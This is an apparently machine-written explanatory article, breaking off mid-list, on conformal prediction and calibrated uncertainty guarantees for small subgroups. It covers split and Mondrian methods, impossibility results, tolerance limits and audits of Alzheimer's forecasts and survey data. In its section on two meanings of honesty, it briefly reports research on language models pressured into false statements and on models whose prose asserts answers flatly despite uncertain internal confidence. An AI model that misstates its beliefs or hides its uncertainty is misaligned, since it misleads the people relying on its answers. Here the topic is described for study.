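# Guaranteed honest uncertainty for subgroups that AI systems rarely saw

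## What a guarantee about uncertainty promises

Uncertainty quantification is the part of statistics and machine learning that studies how much people should trust a prediction. An AI system that reads X-rays, identifies plants or answers questions in prose will produce an answer for nearly any input, but the answer alone doesn't show how likely it is to be wrong. The system can express its uncertainty in three ways. It can return a prediction set, which contains every answer it treats as plausible for that input ("pneumonia or bronchitis"), attach a probability to one answer ("pneumonia, 80%"), or abstain and leave the case to a person.

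These reports are of little use until someone checks them against cases with known answers, because a prediction set can leave out the truth, answers given 80% confidence can be right only 55% of the time, and a system can abstain on easy cases while answering hard ones. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use labelled examples to build prediction sets containing the true answer at a rate the user chooses. Calibration methods adjust probabilities until they match observed frequencies, and multicalibration extends this to many groups at once. Abstention methods aim to control selective risk, the error rate on the inputs the system answers. In their basic form, all these guarantees are averages over a population, so they can hold without protecting a small group within it.

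### Split conformal prediction

Practitioners mostly use the split version of conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes it for any predictive model. An engineer trains the model on one part of the labelled data and holds out the other part, the calibration set of n examples. The rest of the method takes four steps.

1. Choose a score s(x, y), a number that is large when answer y fits input x badly. For numerical predictions a common choice is the distance between y and the model's prediction. For a classifier it can be the probability that the classifier gives to y, with a minus sign in front.
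2. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the n calibration examples.
3. Sort these scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. Here α is the allowed rate of missing the true answer, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input x, return every answer y whose score is at or below the threshold.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, (99+1) × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score, and nine calibration examples lie above it. If that score is −0.08, each new patient's prediction set contains every diagnosis to which the classifier assigns a probability of at least 8%. The set may contain one diagnosis for a clear scan and five for a murky one.

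The proof ranks the score of the new patient's true diagnosis together with the 99 calibration scores, from smallest to largest, assuming for simplicity that no two are equal. If the hundred patients are interchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. The prediction set includes the true diagnosis when its score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. That happens exactly when at most 89 calibration scores are below it, which means its rank is between 1 and 90. The chance of this is 90 in 100.

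For general n, the same count gives coverage of ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which is never less than 1−α. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Candès, 2023) gives the upper limit as 1−α+1/(n+1) when the scores are distinct. Ties can only push coverage up. The "+1" in the formula keeps coverage from falling below the target. With 100 calibration examples and a 90% target, the 90th smallest score would give coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%, so the formula picks the 91st.

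The guarantee is marginal coverage, which means the prediction set contains the true answer with probability at least 1−α, averaged over the whole population. This probability is also averaged over possible calibration sets, so with an unlucky batch of 99 calibration patients, coverage across all later patients can fall below 90%.

The rank argument assumes only that the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite list. Exchangeable examples need not be independent, but they must all follow the same distribution. Calibrating in one hospital and deploying in another will usually break the assumption. Calibrating on the training examples would also break it, because a model tends to fit those examples too closely,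 which makes their scores too small and the threshold too low. The data is split into training and calibration sets to avoid this problem.

The argument doesn't require a good model. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a poor model also reaches 90% coverage, but with large prediction sets, in the extreme case infinite ones. A set that contains every possible answer has perfect coverage but is useless to a doctor. Anyone who checks a coverage figure should therefore also check the set sizes.

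### Calibrated probabilities

A probability makes a different kind of promise. Let f(X) be the probability that a system gives to some yes-or-no outcome Y, for instance that its own answer is right. The system is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

for every value p that it reports. Among the cases given 20%, the outcome occurs in 20%. One simple repair for a model that fails this test is binning: sort the calibration examples into bins by the model's output, and replace the output in each bin with the fraction of cases in which the outcome really occurred.

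A system can also be calibrated without being informative. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of a function that reports the overall frequency for everyone. If 30% of patients have a disease, a system that assigns every patient a 30% risk is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases that share a reported probability. Suppose a system says 70%, and nine tenths of the people who receive that figure belong to a majority for whom the system is right 75% of the time. The system is right 25% of the time for the remaining tenth. The pooled frequency is 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70%, so the system meets the guarantee.

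### What an average can hide

The same thing happens with prediction sets. If the sets always miss the truth for 5% of people and contain it 94.7% of the time for everyone else, marginal coverage is 0.95 × 94.7%, or 90% after rounding. A developer could correctly report this system as valid at the 90% level.

If a group makes up a share π of the population and misses make up at most α of all cases, then in the worst case all the misses fall inside the group, and its miss rate can be as high as α/π. At 90% marginal coverage, a group with a fifth of the population could have coverage of only 50%, and a group with a tenth or less could have none. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Statements that are right 95% of the time on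 average could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older patients.

What the young patient wants is closer to group-conditional coverage, which is coverage computed within one group only:

P(true answer is in the prediction set | the person belongs to group g) ≥ 1−α.

No method can give this guarantee for every possible group, or for each individual input, without assumptions about the data or extremely wide prediction sets. Whoever gives the guarantee therefore has to choose which groups it covers.

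Real gaps are often smaller than the worst case, but not negligible. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, predicted how 4,591 American adults in a Pew survey answered a five-point question on the expected impact of AI. They aimed for 90% coverage with one shared threshold and repeated the test over 100 random splits of the data. Their strongest model achieved 90.5% coverage overall, but coverage across twelve groups defined by race and education ranged from 86.7%, for Black respondents with a college degree, to 92.3%.

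Rafe and Das also report a much larger gap, 13.5 percentage points, between the best and worst group in a typical split. Some groups have only a few dozen people in each test sample, so chance would produce a good part of such a gap even if true coverage were equal everywhere. The 5.6-point range of the long-run averages is the better guide to how the shared threshold affects people.

The cause is in step 3. The threshold is a cut-off in the pooled scores, and most of those scores come from the largest groups. If a small group's errors tend to be larger than the pool's, the shared threshold is too low for that group and its prediction sets are too narrow.

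### Rare in training, rare in calibration

"The system has seen few people like this" can refer to two different shortages.

When a group has too few training examples, the model predicts badly for it and its scores there are large. If the group has enough calibration examples to set its own threshold, the large scores raise that threshold and the group gets wide prediction sets. Wide sets are unwelcome, but they accurately reflect a weak model, and the remedy is a better model. If the group instead shares a threshold with everyone else, its coverage may fall below the target. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) raises this risk for minorities with little training data.

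A shortage of calibration examples is a different problem, because it affects the guarantee itself. Suppose a group has eight labelled examples and the target is 90%. The threshold should be the ⌈9 × 0.9⌉-th smallest score, which is the ninth, but there are only eight. By convention the threshold is then infinite, so the guarantee holds, but only because everyone in the group receives an uninformative set. The alternative is to use the threshold for the whole population, which gives sets of a usable size but doesn't support any claim about this group in particular. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) describes both outcomes among existing methods when an answer class has no calibration examples. Methods that calibrate each class separately return every possible label, while one that pools similar classes falls back on the shared threshold. The paper proposes predicting the missing threshold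 from a description of the class. This is meant to give better sets for such classes, but the guarantee is still only marginal.

Over a wide range of sample sizes, a group has enough calibration examples to get its own threshold but too few to make it reliable. When Rafe and Das gave each of their twelve groups a separate threshold, coverage for Black college graduates, who had about 45 calibration examples, rose from 86.7% to 92.5%, and the group's prediction sets grew by 0.44 answers on a five-point scale. In the largest group, with 355 examples, the sets barely changed. Some of the overshoot comes from rounding, since with 45 examples the formula takes the 42nd smallest score, which gives an expected coverage of 42/46, or 91.3%.

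The two shortages tend to occur together, because training and calibration draw on the same labeled examples. In plant identification, where a few species are common and thousands are rare, *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) notes that training uses up most examples of the rare species and leaves few or none for calibration. But a group can have one shortage without the other. A hospital might buy a model trained on hardly any adolescents and then label 500 adolescent cases itself. The model's prediction sets for adolescents would be wide, but their guarantee would be sound. Conversely, a language model may have been trained on a great deal of text in a language in which nobody has graded its answers. Those answers could be excellent, but there would be no basis for a guarantee about them.

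### Two meanings of "honest"

Writers on uncertainty in statistics and in AI both use the word "honest", and they mean different things by it.

The statistical usage concerns confidence sets, regions computed from data that should contain some unknown quantity θ. Li (1989), in *Honest Confidence Regions for Nonparametric Regression*, is an early example. Robins and van der Vaart (2006), in *Adaptive Nonparametric Confidence Sets*, call a confidence set Cₙ honest if

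lim inf (n→∞) inf (θ∈Θ) P_θ(θ ∈ Cₙ) ≥ 1−α,

where Θ is the collection of all values deemed possible. The infimum over θ stands inside the limit, and that is the whole point. At each sample size coverage has to be close to target or better for the worst θ in the class, so a single sample size serves for all of them. For a "dishonest" set, as *Honest Confidence Sets in Nonparametric IV Regression and Other Ill-Posed Models* (2016) explains, the necessary sample size depends on the unknown truth, and a user cannot know whether the sample in hand is large enough. Honesty in this sense costs width. Robins and van der Vaart concede that smaller sets become possible without it, but they think that dropping it contradicts the very definition of a confidence set.

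Split conformal prediction meets a strong version of this standard. Its target is a future answer rather than a fixed θ, but its coverage bound holds for every exchangeable distribution at every finite sample size. The bound applies only to marginal coverage, which is an average, so a claim about a group needs its own proof over its own stated class of distributions.

In AI, "honest" describes a relation between what a system reports and what its evidence or internal state supports. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists being calibrated as one component of honesty: the model should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test the relation in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first pressure language models to make a false statement about some fact, then ask about the same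 fact several times in neutral terms and take the consistent answer as the model's belief. They score honesty by comparing the statement with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth, so a model can be honest and wrong.

Other definitions compare a model's claims with the evidence for them rather than with its beliefs. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, require claims to be proportionate to their justification. They tested 14 models on questions designed to be beyond the models' knowledge, such as questions about invented entities. How often a model abstained did not reliably predict how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy when it did answer. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to test abstention and confidence separately. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) defines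 the goal as a reported confidence equal to the model's chance of answering that particular question correctly. This is stricter than calibration, and the model that always reports 30% confidence would fail it.

Conformal prediction addresses only the statistical sense of honesty. It uses only the model's scores, so its guarantee would hold even if the model misreported everything it had learned, as long as the examples stayed exchangeable. Calibration and multicalibration also give statistical guarantees when they come with a proof, and they move closer to the AI sense if the user sees the corrected probability, though often the user doesn't. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes models whose internal confidence scores match their accuracy but whose prose asserts everything flatly, so a reader cannot tell a 60% answer from a certain one. Abstention can be honest in either sense: a rule with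 a proven bound on selective risk meets the statistical one, while training a model to admit ignorance aims at the AI one. The confidence that a language model states in its own words belongs only to the AI sense at first, and has no statistical backing until someone compares it with graded answers from the population, and the groups, in which people will rely on it.

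## Which subgroups a guarantee can cover

The most ambitious choice of groups would treat every person as a group of one, so that coverage reaches the target at each input value x:

P(true answer is in the prediction set | X = x) ≥ 1−α.

With pointwise coverage, a patient would know that her own prediction set has a 90% chance of containing the true outcome, given all the information the system has about her.

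### Why the guarantee cannot cover everyone individually

Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, and Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved versions of the same result. Suppose a method has pointwise coverage for every data distribution and no exact input value recurs, as with continuous measurements. If the answer is a number, the prediction interval has infinite expected length at almost every input. If the answer is a label, Vovk showed that the prediction set includes each possible label with probability at least 1−α. With 100 possible diagnoses and a 90% target, the set would contain at least 90 of them on average.

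This is because a finite sample can't rule out unusual behavior at an input it doesn't contain. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. For any distribution P, any input x and any answer y, however absurd, they construct a second distribution that matches P, except that with a tiny probability ε it produces exactly the pair (x, y). Under the second distribution, everyone with input x has the answer y, so the method has to include y in the prediction set at x with probability at least 1−α.

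The two distributions can almost never be told apart from the data. With 1,000 examples and ε at one in a million, the pair (x, y) appears in only about 0.1% of samples. The method therefore behaves almost identically under both distributions, so under P it must also include y at x with probability at least 1−α−0.001. The last term shrinks to zero as ε does. Since y could be any answer, each answer must be in the set with probability at least 1−α.

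The proof holds however smooth and well-behaved the distribution P is, so a method with pointwise coverage cannot give sensible intervals on ordinary data and very wide ones only on strange data. It is as uninformative as a rule that ignores the data and returns every possible answer with probability 1−α and an empty set otherwise.

Inputs that recur are the exception. If the system knows only a person's sex and age band, the same values come up repeatedly, and an engineer can calibrate each one on its own examples. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, studied cases between recurring and unique inputs for a related task, putting a confidence interval around the average answer at each input. They found that, with n examples, the width of these intervals can shrink towards zero only if the number of input values carrying most of the probability is small compared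 with n², which is a million for 1,000 examples. The square appears because a sample of n contains about n²/2 pairs, so a few inputs repeat by chance even when most possible values never appear. Scans and free text practically never repeat, so the impossibility applies to them in full.

### Every group above a minimum size

A natural weaker goal is to protect every group that is not too small, rather than every individual. Barber and colleagues asked for coverage of at least 1−α in every set of inputs that makes up at least a share π of the population, whether or not anyone has named it.

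A simple way to guarantee a miss rate of at most α in every group that makes up at least π of all cases is to run an ordinary method with marginal coverage 1−απ. Misses then make up at most απ of all cases, so even if they all fall inside one such group, its miss rate is at most απ/π = α.

This guarantee requires a much stricter coverage level for everybody. With α = 0.1 and π = 0.05, the goal is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of the population. Then απ = 0.005, so the marginal level is 99.5%. The threshold is the ⌈0.995(n+1)⌉-th smallest calibration score, which exists only if n is at least 199. With exactly 199 examples, it is the largest score, so one mislabelled case could set the width for the whole population. If the errors follow a bell curve, moving from 90% to 99.5% makes an interval 71% wider. Heavier tails make the increase larger.

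Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, applied the same arithmetic to single inputs. If marginal coverage is 99.5%, coverage can be below 90% at the inputs of at most 5% of the population. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the bound doesn't identify which 5%. Colombo also derived a sharper bound from the variance of coverage across inputs, but using it requires an estimate of coverage at each input with a known maximum error, which a finite sample can't provide without further assumptions.

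Barber and colleagues then proved that no method does essentially better than the fallback. Let L(1−a) be the shortest average interval length that someone who knew the true distribution could achieve at marginal coverage 1−a. If inputs don't recur, any method that protects all groups of share π has

expected length ≥ min over c between 0 and 1 of [(1−α)/(1−cα)] × L(1−cαπ).

The constant c accounts for methods that occasionally return an empty set at random and make their other sets wider. This gains little, because the fraction is never below 1−α and L(1−cαπ) is never below L(1−απ). In the example, every such method therefore needs at least 90% of the length of the best possible 99.5% interval. The bound doesn't depend on n, so collecting more labels doesn't help. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) calls coverage of this kind a trivial corollary of methods that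 don't condition on anything.

The 99.5% level comes from the possibility of a hidden group. Consider the 5% of cases whose outcomes are the most extreme for people with their inputs. Nobody could define this group in advance, because membership depends on the outcome. But when each input appears only once, nobody can tell from the data whether these cases were a run of bad luck or a hidden type of person whose outcomes are always extreme. A guarantee for every group of that size must hold in the second case too, so at least 90% of the extreme cases must fall inside their intervals. At most a tenth of the 5%, or 0.5% of the population, may fall outside, which requires 99.5% coverage overall.

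Barber and colleagues make this rigorous by drawing a very long list of cases from the population and then sampling from the list. Each input on the list has a single outcome, so the extreme cases on the list are a group defined by inputs. A sample of n cases from a long enough list almost never contains the same case twice, so it looks like a sample from the original population.

### Groups chosen in advance

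The hidden group is a problem only because the guarantee must cover every conceivable group. Lei and Wasserman avoided this by dividing the inputs into cells and requiring coverage within each cell. This is feasible because each cell has positive probability, so more examples from it appear as the sample grows.

Vovk ran a test on 4,601 emails, grouped by whether they were actually spam or legitimate. With one shared threshold and a 5% target, the average miss rates over eight runs were 9.1% for spam and 3.6% for legitimate email. With a separate threshold for each group, both rates were about 5.1%. As a rule of thumb, Vovk suggests keeping at least 100 examples in a typical category.

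People often want guarantees for overlapping groups, such as women, diabetics and the over-65s, or for a continuum of groups, such as the patients similar to each individual patient. Barber and colleagues allow any collection of groups and measure its richness by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A collection shatters a set of points if, for every subset, some group contains the points in that subset and none of the others. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the collection can shatter.

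Groups of the form "everyone older than a" have VC dimension 1. They can shatter one person but not two, because no such group contains the younger person without the older. Groups of the form "everyone aged between a and b" have dimension 2. They can shatter two people but not three, because no such group contains the youngest and the oldest without the one in between. If each person has d numerical features and a group consists of everyone whose weighted sum of features exceeds a cut-off, the dimension is d+1. It is also d+1 for balls, the groups of people within some distance of a given point. A list of K groups has dimension at most log₂ K, since shattering m people takes 2^m different groups. A list of 1,000 named groups therefore has dimension at most 9, while the collection of all possible groups has infinite dimension.

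VC dimension matters here because the hidden-group argument needs a group that contains the extreme cases and no others. Barber and colleagues proved a bound in each direction:

- **Too rich.** If the collection can shatter almost every set of 2n+2 points, the earlier lower bound returns in full, and nothing beats the fallback. The proof uses n+1 extreme cases and n+1 others, and the collection has to be able to separate them. (This version requires coverage for all exchangeable data. For independent draws, their proof needs a dimension of about n².)
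- **Simple enough.** If the VC dimension is well below πn/log n, a modified split conformal method, which a later section describes, gives intervals close to the best ones of its type. Its coverage guarantee holds for any collection, however rich, so the dimension affects only the width.

The first bound can apply in practice. If a system represents each text by 4,096 numbers, and the guarantee must cover every group that a linear rule on those numbers can define, then the collection of groups has dimension 4,097. With 2,000 labelled examples, no method can do better than the fallback. A list of 1,000 named groups over the same texts has a far lower dimension.

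Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu (2023), in *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning*, summarise the two bounds by calling bounded VC dimension both sufficient and necessary. But for a fixed sample, the bounds are far apart. With 10,000 calibration examples and π = 0.05, πn/log n is about 54, whereas the impossibility result applies only from a VC dimension of around 20,000. The upper bound also contains constants that Barber and colleagues leave unspecified, so we can use it to see how the requirements scale but not to calculate how many labels are needed.

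Later work narrowed the gap for guarantees that hold for most calibration samples. Areces, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Two fundamental limits for uncertainty quantification in predictive inference*, proved that for a collection of VC dimension d the worst-case coverage error can't shrink faster than √(d/n). Duchi (2025), in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, gave a nearly matching guarantee for a list of d groups. With high probability, the miss rate in a group of share π exceeds α by at most a constant times

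√(α d log n / (πn)) + d log n / (πn).

Here πn is the expected number of calibration examples from the group. Adding groups to the list weakens the bound for all of them, and a group's bound is also weaker when its share is small.

The groups therefore have to be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration answers. An analyst who inspects the errors first and then defines a group to fit them is choosing from nearly all possible groups, and no useful guarantee exists for the full collection.

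### What smoothness assumptions buy

To make a claim about individuals, an analyst has to assume something about the data. The usual assumption is smoothness, meaning that people with similar inputs have similarly distributed answers. This rules out the odd spot in the impossibility proof and lets the analyst learn about a person from others with similar inputs.

Lei and Wasserman let their cells shrink as the sample grows. Under regularity conditions, coverage at every input then reaches the target, but only in the limit of infinite data. Vovk notes that under stronger assumptions, such as a linear model with Gaussian errors, useful intervals with pointwise coverage exist even for finite samples.

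Even with smoothness assumptions, the problem can require a lot of data. Lee and Barber cite the standard result that the length of a confidence interval for the average answer can shrink like n^(−β/(2β+d)), where n is the number of data points, d the number of features and β the degree of smoothness. With β = 1, halving the length takes 8 times as much data for one feature and 4,096 times as much for ten. *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets* (2026) has a similar result for prediction sets. Even under smoothness assumptions, the worst-case coverage error of sets with roughly the right size can't fall faster than the slow rates known from estimating smooth curves and densities.

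The larger drawback is having to trust an assumption about smoothness. Lee and Barber point out that no method can achieve the rate for the average answer unless the analyst knows β. The data can't reveal β, for the same reason that they can't rule out an unseen odd spot. If the analyst assumes too much smoothness, the intervals will be too narrow, and the sample may show no sign of the error. The risk is greatest for people unlike most of the sample, because their nearest neighbours in the data may belong to the majority. The claim about them then rests on an assumption that they resemble the majority.

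A guarantee for a named group is easier to check, because anyone with enough fresh labelled examples from the group can count how often the prediction sets contain the true answer.

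## Calibrating one small group by itself

The most direct way to give a named group its own guarantee is to run split conformal prediction on that group's calibration examples alone. If every case belongs to exactly one group, an engineer can repeat this for each group. Researchers call this Mondrian conformal prediction, after the painter who divided his canvases into rectangles.

### One threshold per group

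Vovk starts with a rule that assigns each example to one group. The rule can use the input, the answer or both, and the engineer may build it from the training data. For a group with n calibration examples, the threshold is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score within the group. The earlier rank argument then applies within the group, so coverage there is at least 1−α. This requires only that a new case from the group is exchangeable with the group's calibration examples, so data from other groups doesn't affect the guarantee.

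The groups can also be the answers themselves, such as diagnoses. Nobody knows a new patient's diagnosis in advance, so the system checks the score of each candidate diagnosis against its own threshold. It includes a rare disease in the prediction set if the disease's score is no higher than the threshold computed from earlier patients who had it. This limits how often the sets leave out the disease for people who have it.

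Calibrating one group by itself makes no use of labels from other groups. With n labelled examples and a target of 1−α, the threshold exists only if (n+1)(1−α) ≤ n, or n ≥ 1/α − 1. The group therefore needs at least ⌈1/α⌉ − 1 labelled examples, which is 9 for a 90% target, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

### Coverage for the sample in hand

A group that just reaches this minimum gets a finite but unreliable threshold. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples, but a hospital draws only one sample and may then use the resulting threshold for months. Its patients depend on the true coverage of that one threshold, which is the share of all future cases in the group whose prediction sets would contain the correct answer.

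Angelopoulos and colleagues give the distribution of true coverage for independent examples without tied scores. If the threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, true coverage has a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution, with mean k/(n+1). With 19 examples and a 95% target, the threshold is the largest score, so the distribution is Beta(19, 1). Its mean is 19/20, which equals the target, but true coverage falls below 95% in 38% of samples and below 90% in 13.5%.

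The last figure follows from the group's 90% point, the score that 90% of its cases stay below. True coverage is under 90% exactly when the threshold lies below this point. Since the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores, this happens when all 19 lie below the point, which has probability 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%.

By the same calculation, if the threshold is the largest of n scores, true coverage is below 90% with probability 0.9ⁿ. For a failure probability δ of at most 5%, n must be at least 29, since 0.9²⁸ is 5.2% and 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%. With 29 labels, an engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the group's coverage is at least 90%. Statisticians call such a result a tolerance limit, and Vovk traces it to Samuel Wilks's 1941 work.

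With more labels, the threshold doesn't have to be the largest score. If it leaves r calibration scores above it, true coverage is below 1−α only when at most r of the n scores lie above the (1−α) point. The engineer can use any r for which

P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ r) ≤ δ.

At 90% coverage and 95% confidence, one score can be above the threshold with 46 labels, and two can with 61. Vovk also gives a simpler bound, in which the miss rate exceeds the chosen level by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). That bound needs at least 150 labels to certify 90% coverage, so the exact formula is worth using for small groups.

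| Target coverage | Labels for a finite threshold | Labels for 95% confidence in the target | Expected random draws to find the latter in a 1% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 | 2,900 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 | 5,900 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 | 29,900 |

The last column shows why calibrating small groups takes so much labeled data. In a random sample of 2,900 people, a group with a 1% share has 29 members on average, so about half of such samples contain fewer than the 29 needed. A 95% chance of finding at least 29 requires a sample of roughly 3,850 people. If membership is easy to determine, as with age or language, it is far better to look for group members first and label only those. The guarantee still holds as long as the chosen members are a random sample of the group.

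High confidence also makes the sets larger. With 29 labels, the usual threshold for a 90% target is the 27th smallest score, and its true coverage is below 90% in 43% of samples. The tolerance limit uses the largest score, the 29th, which gives an expected coverage of 96.7%.

Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, encountered the same problem in engineering, where a model of an aircraft may have few data points for some parts of the structure. They calculate that with 100 labels and a 90% target, about 46% of thresholds have true coverage below 90%, and about 10% fall below 86%. Their remedy is the tolerance limit, which with 100 labels uses the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st. They provide software for calculating it. If the resulting intervals are too wide, they suggest lowering either the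 minimum coverage or the confidence, so that the user can see how the guarantee has been weakened.

A claim about several groups needs more labels in each. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) notes that a class with 10 labels and a 90% target has a 10.7% chance of true coverage below 80%. Among 100 such classes, about 11 would fall below 80%, even though each has a valid guarantee. To be 95% confident that all twelve groups reach 90% coverage, an engineer can divide the allowed failure probability δ by twelve, which raises the requirement from 29 labels per group to 53.

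### An audit of Alzheimer's forecasts

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, compared shared and separate thresholds on two collections of patient records, ADNI with 400 people and OASIS-3 with 658. Two models forecast biomarkers and cognitive scores 12, 24 and 48 months ahead from each person's first visit alone. Each forecast came with a band around every measurement (26 in ADNI, 7 in OASIS-3), and the team counted a visit as covered only if every measurement available at that visit fell inside its band.

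The team examined nine attributes, including genetic risk, age, race, education and severity of dementia. Before looking at coverage, they chose one subgroup per attribute, taking the highest-risk one where the attribute had a risk direction. OASIS-3 lacks one attribute, which leaves 17 combinations of dataset and attribute, or 68 with two models and two coverage targets (90% and 95%). In 57 of the 68, a standard method's coverage in the chosen subgroup was more than one percentage point below the target.

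The 57 failing combinations in the abstract must include some where separate thresholds failed, though the abstract attributes all 57 to population-wide bands. In the detailed results, shared thresholds fell short in 44% of cases and separate thresholds in 71%. The count of 57 probably includes every combination where at least one method failed.

The most striking case is people with two copies of APOE e4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The target was 95% coverage, but separate thresholds covered only 58% of their visits, while the shared threshold covered 96%. These figures come from only 45 test visits, and the 95% interval around the 58% runs from 51% to 78%, but the shortfall is still far too large to be chance.

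Much of this shortfall comes from a choice Zhong and colleagues made. When a group had too few labels for a finite threshold, they used the largest observed score as the threshold, because an infinite band is no use to a clinician. With n labels, this substitute has an expected coverage of n/(n+1), which is 50% for one label and 67% for two. Across 1,346 small calibration groups in ADNI, observed coverage almost exactly matched the general formula k/(n+1), where k is the rank of the score used as the threshold. The 58% therefore shows the effect of replacing an infinite band with a finite one while keeping the 95% label. It doesn't contradict the Mondrian guarantee, which would have required infinite bands here. A safer system would report that it has no usable band for these patients.

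The other cause is that some groups have heavier error tails, meaning large forecasting errors are more common. A shared threshold is too low for these groups, and more data cannot fix this. Among groups with enough data to tell, the higher a group's own threshold was relative to the shared one, the lower its coverage under the shared threshold (correlation −0.83). Coverage fell short by an average of 6.1 percentage points for groups at high clinical risk. Demographic groups showed no shortfall on average, but coverage was about 5 points short for people over 80 and up to 9 points short for people with little education.

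Rarity and heavy tails call for different remedies. People with at least one copy of APOE e4 were numerous but had heavy tails. At the 90% target, the shared threshold covered 88.9% of their visits, and calibrating it on more data lowered coverage to 86.2%. A separate threshold covered 91.6%. For people with severe dementia, who were rare, a separate threshold reduced coverage at the 95% target from 87.5% to 72.5%.

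### Repairing a thin group

Zhong and colleagues kept the separate thresholds and added two fixes. The larger gain came from cross-conformal pooling, which reuses data to get more calibration labels. They split the patients into ten parts and trained ten models, so that each patient's score came from a model that had not trained on that patient. To calibrate forecasts for one part, they pooled the scores from the other nine. This raised the typical number of calibration visits per group and forecast date from about 17 to about 78. Coverage for people with severe dementia rose from 72.5% to 95%, and the bands became twice as wide.

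The other repair uses the shared threshold as a floor, so a group's own threshold applies only when it is higher. This can only widen a band, so it never reduces coverage. It made little difference for single attributes but helped in some intersections. For people who had both an APOE e4 copy and a low score on a standard memory test, it raised coverage from 89% to 93%, against a 95% target.

With both repairs, 91% of the high-risk subgroups reached their target, and the median band was 1.2 times as wide as the pooled shared band. The method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, which the next section describes, achieved almost the same coverage but with wider bands for the rare clinical groups. Neither repair brought the smallest groups up to their target. People with both an APOE e4 copy and severe dementia had about 12 calibration visits even after pooling, and their coverage stayed near 91%,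 close to the 12/13 that the formula gives for the largest of 12 scores.

Pooling also weakens the guarantee. The scores come from ten different models, so the simple rank argument no longer applies, and the proven marginal coverage drops from 1−α to about 1−2α. For a 90% target, this means about 80%. Coverage on the two datasets tested was much better, but that doesn't guarantee coverage for any group.

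The tolerance limit is lost as well. Split conformal prediction controls coverage for the sample in hand because it calibrates one fixed model on data not used to train it. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that many other methods cannot do so without stronger assumptions. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) uses one such assumption, that small changes to the training data barely change the model's predictions. This assumption is least plausible for a rare group, because a handful of patients may determine what the model predicts for people like them.

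### A survey in which separate thresholds widened the gap

Rafe and Das had more labels per group, between 32 and 355, so they never needed an infinite threshold. They still found that separate thresholds could widen the differences between groups. In their survey of attitudes to AI, the average gap between the best-covered and worst-covered of the twelve race-by-education groups rose from 13.5 to 14.7 percentage points. The prediction sets also grew slightly, from 3.24 to 3.28 of the five possible answers.

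This is compatible with the earlier improvement for Black college graduates because the two results measure different things. Separate thresholds narrowed the range between groups from 5.6 to 3.8 percentage points if one first averages each group's coverage over the 100 random splits. The wider gap appears if one compares the best and worst groups within each split and then averages the differences.

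The Beta law explains most of this. With 32 labels, a group's true coverage varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points with 355 labels. Separate thresholds remove a steady disadvantage for some groups but add random error for all, especially the smallest. An agency that calibrates once gets a single draw of that error. Chance in the small test groups also contributes to the gap, so the increase of 1.3 points before rounding is only modest evidence of harm, though the same pattern appeared with all three models that used information about the respondents.

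A compromise is to mix the two thresholds. Rafe and Das gave a group with n labels the threshold

w × (its own threshold) + (1−w) × (the shared threshold), where w = n/(n+50).

A group with 32 labels then relies mostly on the shared threshold, while a group with 355 relies mostly on its own. The gap was 13.3 points, about the same as with the shared threshold. The largest increase in set size for any group fell from 0.44 answers to 0.16. The mixed threshold doesn't guarantee coverage for the group, because it is no longer a score of known rank.

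Rafe and Das also tried to make the calibration more representative by using the survey's population weights to compute the separate thresholds. This reduced overall coverage to 89.8% and widened the gap to 17.7 points. Weighting a few people heavily leaves even less information in a small group.

### Borrowing labels from similar groups

If a group has too few labels of its own, an engineer can add labels from other groups with similar errors. Ding and colleagues did this for image classifiers with up to 1,000 classes, using a method called clustered conformal prediction. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a single threshold shared by all classes and set for 90% coverage produced prediction sets that included the correct label for 99.2% of flamingos but only 50.8% of water jugs.

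1. Split the calibration set into two parts.
2. In the first part, describe each class by a few quantiles of its scores, such as the median and the 90% point.
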